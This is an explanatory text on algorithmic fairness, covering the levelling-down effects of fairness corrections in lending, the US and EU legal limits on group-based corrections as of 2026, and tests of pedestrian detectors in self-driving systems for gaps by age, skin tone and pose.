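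Requiring groups to be equal doesn't set the level at which they should be equal, so software that also has to preserve accuracy usually raises borderline cases in the worse-off group and lowers them in the better-off group. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and AIF360, and found this pattern each time. They acknowledge that the pattern alone doesn't show whether the better-off group's losses were avoidable.

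Philosophers have long argued about such cases. Anyone who values equality for its own sake has to accept that levelling down, which makes the better-off worse off without helping anyone, improves matters in at least one respect. Critics see this as a reason to reject the view. Most egalitarians reply that they also value welfare, so levelling down can still be worse overall. Others avoid the problem by giving priority to the worst off, or by asking only that everyone have enough.

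Levelling down sometimes serves a further purpose. When Benton County, Oregon, faced a legal challenge over same-sex marriage, it stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the question was settled. This pressured the state on behalf of the couples the state had excluded. By contrast, Jackson, Mississippi, closed its public swimming pools rather than integrate them, which formally treated everyone alike but insulted the city's Black residents. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that levelling down with fairness software rarely serves a purpose like Benton County's, and that the software's users seldom know they are doing it.

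The objection has less force when the groups compete for something scarce. If the lender can make only 520 loans, every extra loan to group B means one fewer for group A, so group A's loss benefits someone in group B. The objection is stronger for cancer diagnosis, because diagnosing one patient does not normally prevent another from being diagnosed. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) separates the losses that a fixed budget makes unavoidable from those that the correction adds.

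### Set a minimum rate for every group

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose requiring every group to reach a minimum rate instead of requiring equal rates. Lowering a better-off group's rate doesn't help software meet this requirement unless doing so frees resources for somebody else.

Suppose the lender requires a true positive rate of at least 0.75 for each group. Group A is already at 0.80, so its loans don't change. Group B needs 10 more approvals of qualified people, which takes 40 extra loans if the lender chooses at random among the Group B applicants it refused. Total errors rise from 188 to 208, and the gap between the groups' true positive rates shrinks from 10 points to 5.

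If the lender can make only 520 loans, it can't keep this promise without better scores. Moving 40 loans from group A to group B at random would lower group A's rate to 0.71. The highest rate the lender can guarantee both groups is about 0.74, which it reaches by moving 29 loans. In this case, raising the lower rate as far as possible makes the two rates equal.

On census data, Mittelstadt and colleagues raised women's selection rate to match men's without changing the men's. This reduced accuracy more than ordinary equalisation did, because it changed predictions about which the model was more confident. When they raised women's rate only as far as ordinary equalisation did, again leaving men's unchanged, accuracy was higher than under ordinary equalisation. They reported results on the data used to fit the corrections because results on new data were noisier, so the experiment demonstrates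 the idea but doesn't show how reliably it works. The approach also increases the total number of favourable decisions, which a lender has to pay for.

Somebody must still choose the minimum, and a low one may change nothing. A minimum of 0.70 would leave the lending example as it is. The rule must also require each group to reach the minimum, whatever happens in the others. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) warns that requiring an equal share of each group to be above some threshold can still cause levelling down, because lowering the higher shares also makes them equal.

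### When the people approved later default

A loan can count as a success when it is approved and still harm the borrower later. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018) notes that a default lowers the borrower's credit score as well as the bank's profit, and examines which approval cut-offs would improve a disadvantaged group's scores over time.

Suppose repayment raises a borrower's score by one point and default lowers it by one. Group B's original 160 loans add 140 points and remove 20, a net gain of 120. Approving one in three of the people refused adds 20 repayments and 60 defaults, so the net gain falls to 80. The correction has equalised the true positive rates and left the group's scores lower than they would have been without it. More generally, if repayment adds g points and default removes l, an extra loan raises the expected score only if the chance of repayment is above

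$$\frac{l}{g+l}.$$

If a default lowers a borrower's credit score by twice as much as a repayment raises it, a loan is likely to help the borrower's score on average only if their chance of repaying exceeds 67%. Only 25% of the people refused in group B would repay, so a lender that cares about their future scores needs a way to identify those who are likely to repay before lending to them.

The calculation depends on knowing how a loan affects a borrower. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) notes that the 2018 analysis assumes this effect is known exactly, and proposes a method that instead learns from observed results, such as applicants' savings some time after a decision. To use this method, the lender must follow its applicants long enough to collect those results.

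*Simulating Eutopia* (2026) argues that deliberately trying out policies that might do harm would be unethical and would conflict with fair-lending rules, so researchers rely on simulations. It also notes that ordinary credit datasets record what happened under a single approval policy. In its simulation, approvals can change people's wealth, and refusals can affect how many members of a group apply later. A test on old records shows neither effect.

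Lenders also see repayment only for the people they approve. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) simulates borrowers with scores from 1 to 10 and a lending policy that must learn from these partial outcomes. With well-chosen settings, the policy was as fair over time as one that had access to every outcome. It approved too many people when the settings were poorly chosen, and its accuracy differed widely between groups that were not equally qualified.

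### When the population changes

Even without such feedback, a correction can stop working because the applicants change. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, studied the case where a group's base rate p (the share who repay) changes, but the people who repay have the same mix of characteristics as before, and so do the people who don't. A model's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) for the group then stay the same, but the group's selection rate changes because it equals p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR.

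Approving one in three of the people refused in group B happens to give both groups a true positive rate of 0.80 and a selection rate of 0.60. If a recession then lowers both base rates by 10 percentage points, the true positive rates remain equal, but the selection rates fall to 0.53 in group A and 0.56 in group B. Group A's selection rate falls more because the correction raised group B's false positive rate to 0.40, compared with 0.133 in group A, so group B's approvals depend less on who can repay.

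Asiaee and Aryan confirmed this on artificial data. The gap in error rates stayed near 3 points however much the base rates changed, while the gap in selection rates grew from almost nothing to more than 20 points. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) found a similar pattern in models trained to hide group membership among people with the same outcome. As base rates moved apart, the gap in error rates stayed at 3 to 5 points, but the gap in selection rates grew from 1 point to 32.

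A lender that needs equal selection rates can restore them without waiting for repayments. Asiaee and Aryan estimate the new base rates from the scores of recent applicants, adjust the scores to match, and choose new cut-offs. On census data with moderately changed base rates, this reduced the gap in selection rates from 18.9 points to 1.3, but accuracy fell from 84.6% to 82.1%. On artificial data, choosing new cut-offs without adjusting the scores worked almost as well, leaving a gap of 2.3 points instead of 2.0. However, equalising selection rates there widened the gap in error rates from 3 points to about 15.

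These tests used data that the researchers had altered to fit their assumption. In a real recession, people who would still repay might have lower savings than before, and the model would refuse more of them. If this affected one group more than the other, the true positive rates would also become unequal. The lender can check this only after enough of its new loans have been repaid or gone into default.

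The mix of applicants can change as well. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) simulates this by reweighting existing records, which a lender could do with its own files before releasing a model. One method it compares, Shifty, can return no solution instead of a model, and at some settings it did so in up to 5 of 10 runs. The study excluded those runs, so Shifty's results cover only the runs that produced a model.

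Reweighting can also change how much accuracy a correction appears to sacrifice. *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (2026) recommends measuring the effect of matching the data to the target population separately from the effect of the fairness requirement. For example, a lender expanding into a new region would first reweight its records to resemble the people there and measure the uncorrected model's accuracy on the reweighted records. It would then add the correction and attribute only the further change in accuracy to fairness.

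## Establish what the law allows

The method an employer or lender uses to correct a gap between groups can be illegal. Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment, forbids both disparate impact and disparate treatment. Many corrections reduce disparate impact by treating people differently because of their group, which is disparate treatment.

### Griggs and Ricci

The US rule against disparate impact comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* (1971). The company required a high school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test for jobs that only white employees had previously held. These requirements excluded Black applicants at a much higher rate. The company had not shown that either requirement predicted job performance, and employees who met neither were doing the work satisfactorily. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme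 Court ruled unanimously against the company. It held that a requirement that excludes a group and is unrelated to the job is illegal even if the employer has good intentions.

Congress wrote the rule into Title VII in 1991. *Unlawful employment practices* (1995), in the U.S. Code, requires applicants to show first that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. If that defense succeeds, the applicants can still win by identifying an alternative with less impact that the employer refuses to adopt. An employer with the selection rates in the lending example, 60% and 40%, would therefore have to defend the practice but would not automatically lose.

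*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) arose from a city's attempt to avoid a disparate-impact lawsuit. In 2003, New Haven gave exams for promotion to captain and lieutenant in its fire department. On the captain exam, 64% of white candidates passed, compared with 37.5% of both Black and Hispanic candidates. On the lieutenant exam, the pass rates were 58% for white candidates, 32% for Black candidates and 20% for Hispanic candidates. All of these gaps violate the 80% rule, and under the city's promotion rules, no Black candidate could have been promoted to the positions then open. The city threw out the results. White and Hispanic firefighters who had passed the exams then sued.

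The Supreme Court ruled for them, five to four. It held that the city had acted because of race, which Title VII allows only if an employer has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The pass rates alone did not meet that standard. The city would have been liable only if the exams were unrelated to the job or it had refused an equally valid alternative, and it had little evidence of either. The company that wrote the exams had interviewed officers and ridden along with them to learn what the jobs required.

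The timing of a correction matters under *Ricci*. Before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. Once candidates have taken it, they can expect the employer not to change the results because of race.

### Testing and changes to training data

Testing is the task least open to legal challenge, because measuring a gap changes nobody's result. A test on invented applicants doesn't require knowing any real person's group. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel issued an opinion calling the federal hiring guidelines unconstitutional. The Office objects that the guidelines push employers into studying racial outcomes, but it does not call such studies illegal, and it accepts statistics as one kind of evidence of intentional discrimination. A test that finds a gap can therefore be used against an employer in a lawsuit, which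 is a reason to test software before release, when *Ricci* leaves the most room to redesign it.

The legal risk of correcting data depends largely on whether the finished system needs to know each new applicant's group. A system trained on relabelled or reweighted data does not. Suppose the lender changes 96 labels in its old file, then trains a model on the result without the group column. No past applicant's decision changes, and two new applicants with identical records get the same score. This resembles the design stage that *Ricci* protects, although the Court was considering exams and did not rule on training data.

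The Office of Legal Counsel takes the stricter view that even a race-neutral step is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance, because it disadvantages members of the other group. Relabelling by race would probably fail that test. But the Office also says that refusing an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact can be evidence of discrimination. An employer could hardly be liable both for refusing such an alternative and for adopting it. The safest correction is therefore probably to choose the model with the smallest gap between groups from several that predict equally well.

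Feldman and colleagues' repair is riskier in hiring because it changes each new applicant's values according to their rank within their own group. American employment agencies once adjusted test scores in a similar way, and according to *Issues in Equity and Law*, the Labor and Justice Departments disagreed about whether this was legal. In 1991, Congress prohibited employers from adjusting the scores of employment-related tests on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Feldman and colleagues tried their repair on the New Haven exam results, but a city that used it to adjust real candidates' scores by race would violate the statute.

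### Why group cut-offs are the most exposed

The same provision of the 1991 law also forbids employers to "use different cutoff scores" for different groups, which is almost exactly what the usual form of output modification does. The provision has no exception for employers trying to reduce disparate impact, and another part of the law rules out business necessity as a defence to intentional discrimination.

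Group cut-offs are also easy to prove in court. Reject-option classification, for example, can refuse someone in group A and approve someone in group B with a lower score. If an employer treated racial groups this way, a candidate it refused could use the rule in the software, rather than statistics, to show that race made the difference. This would also hold for a candidate from a majority group. The Office of Legal Counsel notes that, under the Supreme Court's decision in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), courts may not impose extra requirements on such plaintiffs.

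An employer might argue that its software's scores are not "employment related tests", a term the provision does not define. Even if that argument succeeded, the general ban on disparate treatment would still apply whenever race or sex is a motivating factor in a decision.

The best precedents for the opposite view are *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979) and *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), in which the Supreme Court allowed some voluntary affirmative action plans. According to a summary by the law firm Husch Blackwell, *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), such plans had to be temporary, flexible and narrowly tailored, and could not unnecessarily harm other employees. Jason Bent argued in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (2020) that these precedents leave room for algorithms designed with race in mind. Pauline Kim argued in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) that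 some uses of race in building a model are not discrimination and so need no special justification.

Kim's argument is more persuasive for training data than for cut-offs, because a developer has to make many choices about data and none of them entitles anyone to a particular model. *Weber* and *Johnson* remain binding on lower courts, but both predate the 1991 ban on separate cut-offs. The Office of Legal Counsel suggests that later decisions, including *Ames* and the 2023 ruling against race-conscious admissions at Harvard, have also undermined them.

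### What changed after April 2025

President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 on April 23, 2025. The law firm Taft's *Executive Order 14281* quotes the order's aim of eliminating disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". According to the White House, the order required all agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority and to reassess pending investigations, lawsuits and settlements that relied on that theory. It also required the Attorney General to repeal or amend the disparate-impact regulations under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers recipients of federal money.

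The Justice Department rescinded its own Title VI disparate impact provisions in December 2025. The Transportation Department announced a similar change in June 2026 (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026), and the Education Department followed in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (October 2026) describes a final rule from the health department. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the Federal Trade Commission has also given up disparate impact cases, arguing that they exceed its authority.

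The main change for lenders is a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rule that removes disparate impact from the regulation implementing the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA). The CFPB published the rule on April 22, 2026, and it took effect on July 21. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* notes that the deleted wording dated from 1977 and says the change contradicts decades of legal authority. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* cautions that courts may not accept the bureau's reading of the Act. Mortgage lenders face a further risk because the Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015.

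The CFPB rule also narrows an exception that might have supported different cut-offs for different groups. Special purpose credit programs let lenders offer credit on favourable terms to disadvantaged groups. The new rule prohibits or restricts targeting these programs by characteristics such as race, sex or religion, according to Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*. This leaves lenders with even less legal basis for lowering a cut-off for a racial group.

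In employment, the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion of June 9, 2026, would keep disparate impact only as a way to detect likely intentional discrimination. An employer would only have to show that a practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid purpose. Applicants would have to prove that the practice caused the gap between groups and that an alternative would work equally well, including on cost. The opinion presumes that many common requirements, including high school graduation, are job-related. This is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, which struck down a diploma requirement because the employer had not shown it was related to the job. The opinion does not address age discrimination.

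The opinion relies partly on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 decision in which the Supreme Court limited claims under the Voting Rights Act to circumstances that strongly suggest intentional discrimination. A group of former EEOC leaders replied on July 1 that *Callais* concerned a different statute and setting. They pointed out that since 1964 Title VII has prohibited practices that "tend to deprive" people of opportunities, and that the opinion relies heavily on a concurrence in *Ricci* that no other justice joined. They warned that the opinion would encourage employers to use AI screening tools without checking whether the tools predict job performance.

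The former officials have the stronger argument about the statute as written, since Congress expressly included disparate impact in 1991. *Ricci* left open whether that provision is constitutional. The opinion binds only the EEOC, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Husch Blackwell noted in July that Congress had not amended Title VII and that private plaintiffs could still sue.

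The EEOC is cutting back federal guidance and data collection, though. It rescinded its affirmative action guidance on June 30. In July it moved to end the workforce reports that tens of thousands of private employers have had to file each year, according to ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026). It has also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its 1978 hiring guidelines, the source of the 80% rule, for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Withdrawal would remove the guidelines' endorsement of the 80% rule, but courts and auditors could still compare selection rates.

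### State and city rules

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, enforced since July 2023, forbids employers to use certain automated hiring and promotion tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results, including comparisons by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio between groups' selection rates, so an employer whose tool selected one group at 67% of another's rate could publish that figure and keep using the tool without violating this law.

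Other states regulate the effects of automated tools without ordering an audit. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and from using ZIP codes as a proxy for a protected group. California's employment regulations, in effect since October 2025, make an employer's bias testing, or lack of it, relevant evidence in a discrimination case. These rules give employers a reason to keep testing while federal agencies scale back enforcement. But Executive Order 14281 also directed the Attorney General to consider whether federal law overrides state disparate-impact rules, as the National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability* points out.

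### The European Union

European law places tighter restrictions on the data needed for testing. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing data about race, ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. Sex and age are not on the list, so a European lender can usually compare men with women under the ordinary data protection rules but needs one of the exceptions to compare ethnic groups. Guessing ethnicity from names doesn't avoid the restriction, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that Article 9 also covers data that indirectly reveal a sensitive characteristic.

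Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, created an exception that allowed providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. High-risk systems include most software for hiring and credit scoring. Providers had to show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They also had to restrict access to the sensitive data, keep it from other parties and delete it once the bias was corrected.

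Because tests on invented applicants miss proxies such as postcode, a lender has a good argument that it needs to process real people's data.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to providers of all AI systems and models and to deployers, the organisations that use them, according to a document published by the Austrian Parliament. The final agreement kept the "strict necessity" standard, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The resulting law, known as the digital omnibus, is Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The EU published it on July 24, 2026, and IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* gives July 27 as the date it took effect.

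The exception now has its own provision, Article 4a, according to the law firm DLA Piper. It covers providers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of other AI systems, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). The omnibus also postponed the obligations for many high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports. Developers can therefore already use the exception, although many do not yet have to meet the Act's requirement to examine their data for bias.

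A correction can be unlawful even when the law permits processing the sensitive data it uses. EU equality law prohibits direct discrimination, which means treating someone less favourably because of a characteristic such as ethnic origin. A higher cut-off for one ethnic group would be hard to defend unless it qualified as positive action, the EU's term for measures that compensate for disadvantage. Using separate cut-offs also requires knowing every new applicant's ethnicity for as long as the system runs, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to delete the data once the bias is corrected.

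The position in December 2026 is roughly as follows:

| Task | US employment | US lending | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on invented applicants | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed; usually needs no sensitive data |
| Compare recorded decisions by group | Allowed; New York City requires it for some tools | Allowed, but lenders often lack data on race | Sensitive data only if strictly necessary, with safeguards |
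| Relabel or reweight training data by group | Unsettled; the Justice Department's reasoning counts against it | Unsettled | Sensitive data only if strictly necessary; equality law still applies |
| Adjust new applicants' test scores by group | Prohibited for race, color, religion, sex and national origin | High risk of disparate treatment | High risk of direct discrimination |
| Set separate cut-offs by group | Prohibited on employment tests for the same characteristics | High risk; the CFPB has narrowed the main exception | High risk unless it qualifies as positive action |

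## Test a driving system for group differences

A driving system can treat one group of pedestrians worse than another if it detects a smaller share of that group, or stops for a smaller share of those it detects. Rules on hiring and lending protect people who apply for something, which pedestrians don't do, but researchers test for both problems with methods like those used on lenders. They compare how the system treats different groups in recorded images, or change one detail about a pedestrian and see whether the system's decision changes.

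### Where a group difference can enter

A driving system works in stages. Perception turns readings from cameras, and in some cars radar and laser scanners (lidar), into a list of nearby objects with their positions and likely paths. Planning uses this list to decide what the car should do, such as stop or change lanes. Control carries out the plan by steering, braking and accelerating.

Errors in perception affect every later step in a driving system. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. According to *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake, 2024), the car's software classified her as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle, and its predictions of where she would go also changed.

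A group difference can enter perception if the software misses some people more often, or if it predicts their movements from the way most people walk. It can enter planning if the planner receives information about who the pedestrian is. Control receives only the plan, so it can pass on a difference but is unlikely to create one. Moura (2022), in *Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in Autonomous Vehicles*, reports a case that involved both perception and planning. A researcher tested a model with images of a friend who propels her wheelchair backwards with her feet. The model failed to recognise her as a person and indicated that the car should proceed, in which case the car would have hit her. This is a single anecdote, but it shows how people who move in unusual ways could be at risk.

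Small differences at separate stages can add up. Suppose a detector finds 90% of pedestrians in one group and 80% in another, and the planner stops the car for 95% and 90% of the detected pedestrians in those groups. The car then stops for 85.5% of the first group (0.90 × 0.95) and 72% of the second (0.80 × 0.90). This gap of 13.5 percentage points is larger than the gap at either stage. Only a test of the whole system measures the total gap, though testing each stage separately helps engineers find the fault.

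### How often detectors miss each group

*Unveiling the Blind Spots* (Li, Sarro and colleagues, 2023) used 8,311 street images from Europe and the United States to test eight pedestrian detectors that are common in driving research. Two annotators independently labelled pedestrians as male or female and as adults or children, and an arbitrator helped to settle disagreements. The annotators labelled only people who were at least 50 pixels tall and mostly unobstructed, so the test covers the easier cases.

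A detector draws a box around each person it finds. Li and colleagues counted a pedestrian as detected if the area shared by this box and the correct one was more than half of the area the two boxes cover together. They then compared miss rates.

On average, the detectors missed about 44% of children and 24% of adults, a gap of 20.14 percentage points. The gap was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. By comparison, the average gap between women and men was 1.19 points, and the gap between skin tones was 0.44 points.

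Only 591 of the 20,115 people with age labels were children. For a single detector that misses 44% of them, the margin of error is about 4 points, far too small to explain the age gap. Li and colleagues also repeated the test with all the children but only 80%, 60%, 40% or 20% of the adults, and the gap hardly changed. These checks concern only the test images, so they don't show whether the detectors do worse on children because the training images included few of them.

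The results for each detector, using 80% of the adults, were:

| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Gap in points | Children's rate ÷ adults' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.1% | 26.6% | 21.5 | 5.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 26.1% | 20.9 | 5.0 |
| YOLOX | 12.7% | 42.5% | 29.8 | 3.3 |
| RetinaNet | 14.3% | 44.3% | 30.1 | 3.1 |
| MGAN | 33.2% | 46.5% | 13.4 | 1.4 |
| ALFNet | 36.4% | 53.5% | 17.1 | 1.5 |
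| CSP | 37.5% | 50.4% | 12.9 | 1.3 |
| PRNet | 44.4% | 61.3% | 16.9 | 1.4 |

CSP has the smallest gap but misses nearly twice as many children as Faster R-CNN. Choosing a detector by its gap would therefore put more children at risk, along with far more adults. The gap is still worth measuring, because the danger to children doesn't show in the overall miss rate. Almost everyone in the images is an adult, and Faster R-CNN misses only about one adult in 20, so its overall miss rate is nearly as low.

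The gender gap appeared mostly at night. In an earlier version of the study, the average miss rates were 20.2% for men and 20.0% for women by day, and 36.6% and 40.1% at night. Six of the eight detectors missed women significantly more often than men at night. Women's height, clothing or distance from the car could each have contributed. In the later figures, the age gap also grew, from 22.45 percentage points by day to 25.48 at night.

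### Why studies disagree about skin tone

The detectors missed 30.15% of light-skinned people and 29.71% of dark-skinned people, a gap of 0.44 percentage points. With 789 dark-skinned people in the test, a miss rate near 30% for a single detector has a margin of error of about 3.2 points, so these data show no clear difference in either direction.

The earlier version of the study reported a 7.5-point gap in miss rate against dark-skinned people. King's College London's *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023) publicised that figure. Nearly all of the gap came from two detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet. Each missed 38.78% of dark-skinned people, compared with 8% and 11% of light-skinned people. The other six detectors had an average gap of about 0.2 points. In the later results, YOLOX and RetinaNet both missed fewer than 6% of dark-skinned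 people at every level of image contrast. A change that large suggests a mistake in the original run, and the 7.5-point figure should no longer be used.

Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, had also found that detectors performed worse on dark-skinned people. They used American driving images from BDD100K and labelled people by whether their skin was in the lighter or darker half of the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to predict sunburn. For the larger set of images, they hired three online workers to label each person and kept the labels on which at least two agreed. Li and colleagues later reused those labels.

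Wilson and colleagues measured average precision, a score that rewards a detector for finding people and penalises it for boxes that contain nobody. They calculated it with two standards of overlap. If a box is the right size but too far to one side by a fifth of its width, it overlaps the correct box by 67% (0.8 ÷ 1.2). This counts as a detection at the 50% standard but not at the 75% standard. The average scores for eight detectors were:

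| Images from BDD100K | Light- and dark-skinned people | 75% overlap: light, dark | 50% overlap: light, dark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation set | 387 and 100 | 67.1, 55.9 | 92.0, 91.4 |
| Training set | 2,724 and 789 | 62.0, 62.2 | 90.7, 93.2 |
| Training set, unobstructed people only | 1,855 and 570 | 68.6, 65.1 | 94.6, 95.1 |

The widely cited gap, in the first row, was measured at 75% overlap. It almost disappears at 50%, the standard Li and colleagues used. The detectors found about the same share of dark-skinned and light-skinned people, but the boxes fitted dark-skinned people less closely. A poorly fitting box could still cause trouble if the car uses it to estimate a person's distance.

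The gap also disappeared in the larger set. These detectors were trained on different photographs, so the BDD100K training images were new to them and provided a fair test. When Wilson and colleagues excluded people who were partly hidden, a gap of 3.5 points returned at 75% overlap. Li and colleagues therefore found no gap on the same labelled people, and at the same overlap standard, where the earlier study had also found none. The detectors and measures differed, but the choice of images and overlap standard accounts for most of the apparent conflict.

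The 11-point gap is also uncertain. Wilson and colleagues calculated that a single detector's score could be off by 17 points for dark-skinned people and 8 points for light-skinned people. Confirming a 5-point gap would have required about 4,000 dark-skinned and 12,000 light-skinned people. All eight detectors showed the gap, but they were tested on the same 100 dark-skinned people, so their agreement adds little evidence.

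Pathiraja and colleagues found that the choice of images can reverse skin-tone results. They tested DETR, a newer type of detector, on FACET, a set of 32,000 general photographs with labels for ten skin tones. DETR detected people with the lightest skin most often and those with the darkest skin least often. When the researchers used only photographs in which everyone had the same skin-tone label, DETR did better on dark-skinned people than on light-skinned people, although its confidence scores were still higher for light-skinned people. The other people in a photograph, and probably how crowded it is, can therefore affect the comparison.

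### Size and distance

Children's height probably explains much of the age gap. Li and colleagues found that children had smaller boxes than adults, and that people the detectors missed had smaller boxes than people they found. A smaller box contains fewer pixels, so the detector has less information about the person.

Even when children's height explains why a detector misses them more often, the case against the detector is just as strong, because the car is supposed to avoid everyone in the road and a missed child is in the same danger whatever the reason. At Berkeley, by contrast, women's choice of department explained most of the gap in college admission rates, which weakened the case that departments were discriminating.

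Geometry makes this worse, because a person's height in an image is proportional to their real height divided by their distance. Suppose a detector can find an adult 1.75 metres tall from up to 40 metres away. A child 1.10 metres tall appears the same size at 25 metres (40 × 1.10 ÷ 1.75). A car travelling at 50 km/h that takes one second to react and then brakes hard on a dry road needs about 28 metres to stop, so it could stop in time for the adult but not for the child.

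Pathiraja and colleagues tested the effect of body size in Carla, a driving simulator that lets researchers place different pedestrians in the same town in the same weather, which is impossible with recorded images. DETR was worse at detecting small bodies, while gender and skin tone had little effect. For pedestrians close to the car, its confidence scores were the same for small and large bodies. This fits the geometric explanation, but a car that detects a child reliably only at close range may detect them too late.

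The simulation used only ten types of pedestrian, one for each skin tone, so any apparent effect of skin tone could come from some other feature of the figure. The pedestrians' clothes left only their faces and hands exposed. Pathiraja and colleagues suspect that DETR responds to the whole figure, and that clothing may matter more than skin.

Engineers can learn more about the cause by comparing children and adults whose boxes are the same height. If the gap disappears, a higher-resolution camera might help. If it remains, the detector may have learned too little about how children look and move. But this comparison should not replace the ordinary one as a measure of safety, because a child whose box is as tall as an adult's is standing closer to the car.

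### Pose and hidden legs

Some adults' bodies may also be harder to detect. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors on images of 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. The dataset marks 17 points on each body, such as the knees and elbows, and records which are hidden. The researchers used these points to classify each person's pose automatically.

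The average differences in miss rate were:

| Comparison | Difference in miss rate |
|---|---|
| Legs together or parallel, compared with legs apart or bent | 6.8 points higher |
| Straight elbows, compared with a bent elbow | 4.9 points higher |
| Seen from the side, compared with the front | 3.0 points higher |
| Seen from the side, compared with the back | 6.3 points higher |
| An ankle, knee or hip hidden, compared with visible | 21.1 points higher |
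| A wrist, elbow or shoulder hidden, compared with visible | 12.2 points higher |
| An eye, ear or the nose hidden, compared with visible | 4.7 points higher |

People standing still usually have their legs together, and people crossing in front of a car usually appear from the side. The detectors therefore do worse on some of the people a car most needs to detect. The differences were similar when Khoshkdahan and colleagues included only people more than 110 pixels tall, so size in the image does not explain them.

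They did not compare groups of people, but pose could produce a gap if one group more often has a pose that detectors handle badly. For example, parked cars hide more of a child's body than an adult's. Suppose the legs of 60% of children and 40% of adults are hidden, and hidden legs raise everyone's miss rate by 21 points. This alone would make the miss rate about 4 points higher for children (0.20 × 21), even if the detector missed children and adults in the same position equally often. Li and colleagues left out people who were largely hidden, so their figures would not include most of this effect.

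A wheelchair can also hide a person's legs or change their outline. Testing for this requires images of disabled people in traffic, and few datasets have them. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) describes a set of more than 17,000 images of people with wheelchairs, crutches and walking frames, but all show indoor settings such as hospitals. Li and colleagues left disability out because they could not identify it consistently from a car's camera. Moura warns that collecting more data about disabled people could also expose them to surveillance and discrimination.

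Gaps also depend on the minimum confidence the system requires to accept a detection. With no minimum, the larger of two general-purpose YOLOv12 detectors missed 5.5% of pedestrians, and the gap between the two leg positions was 4.6 points. With a minimum of 0.75, it missed 51.3%, and the gap was 15.7 points. With a low minimum, a detector finds more people but also produces more false alarms, which can make a car brake unnecessarily. A fair test should use the same minimum that the car will use.

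### Light and weather

Bad conditions can make everyone harder to detect without widening the gap between groups. In Li and colleagues' study, the detectors missed 17.9% of adults and 39.2% of children in dry weather, and 29.1% of adults and 50.6% of children in rain. Both rates rose by about 11 points, so the gap stayed at about 21 points.

Three detectors had a statistically significant age gap in dry weather but not in rain, probably because the rainy images contained very few children. Every detector's miss rate for children in rain is a multiple of 5%, as would happen if there were 20 children. The gap for PRNet, one of the three, grew from 20.4 points in dry weather to 21.7 in rain, but the sample was too small for that gap to be significant.

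Fog can even narrow a gap between groups. In the simulator, the largest difference in detection between body sizes fell from 9.5 points in clear weather to 3.2 in heavy fog, then rose to 5.0 in the heaviest fog. Fog levelled detection down by making everyone harder to see, which left less room for a difference but made no one safer.

The evidence on contrast is weaker. Li and colleagues sorted the images into three levels of contrast and reported that the highest produced the fairest results. But the age gap was nearly the same at the highest level (18.1 points) and the lowest (18.3), and larger in the middle (21.1), so higher contrast does not steadily reduce the gap.

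### Whether the car stops

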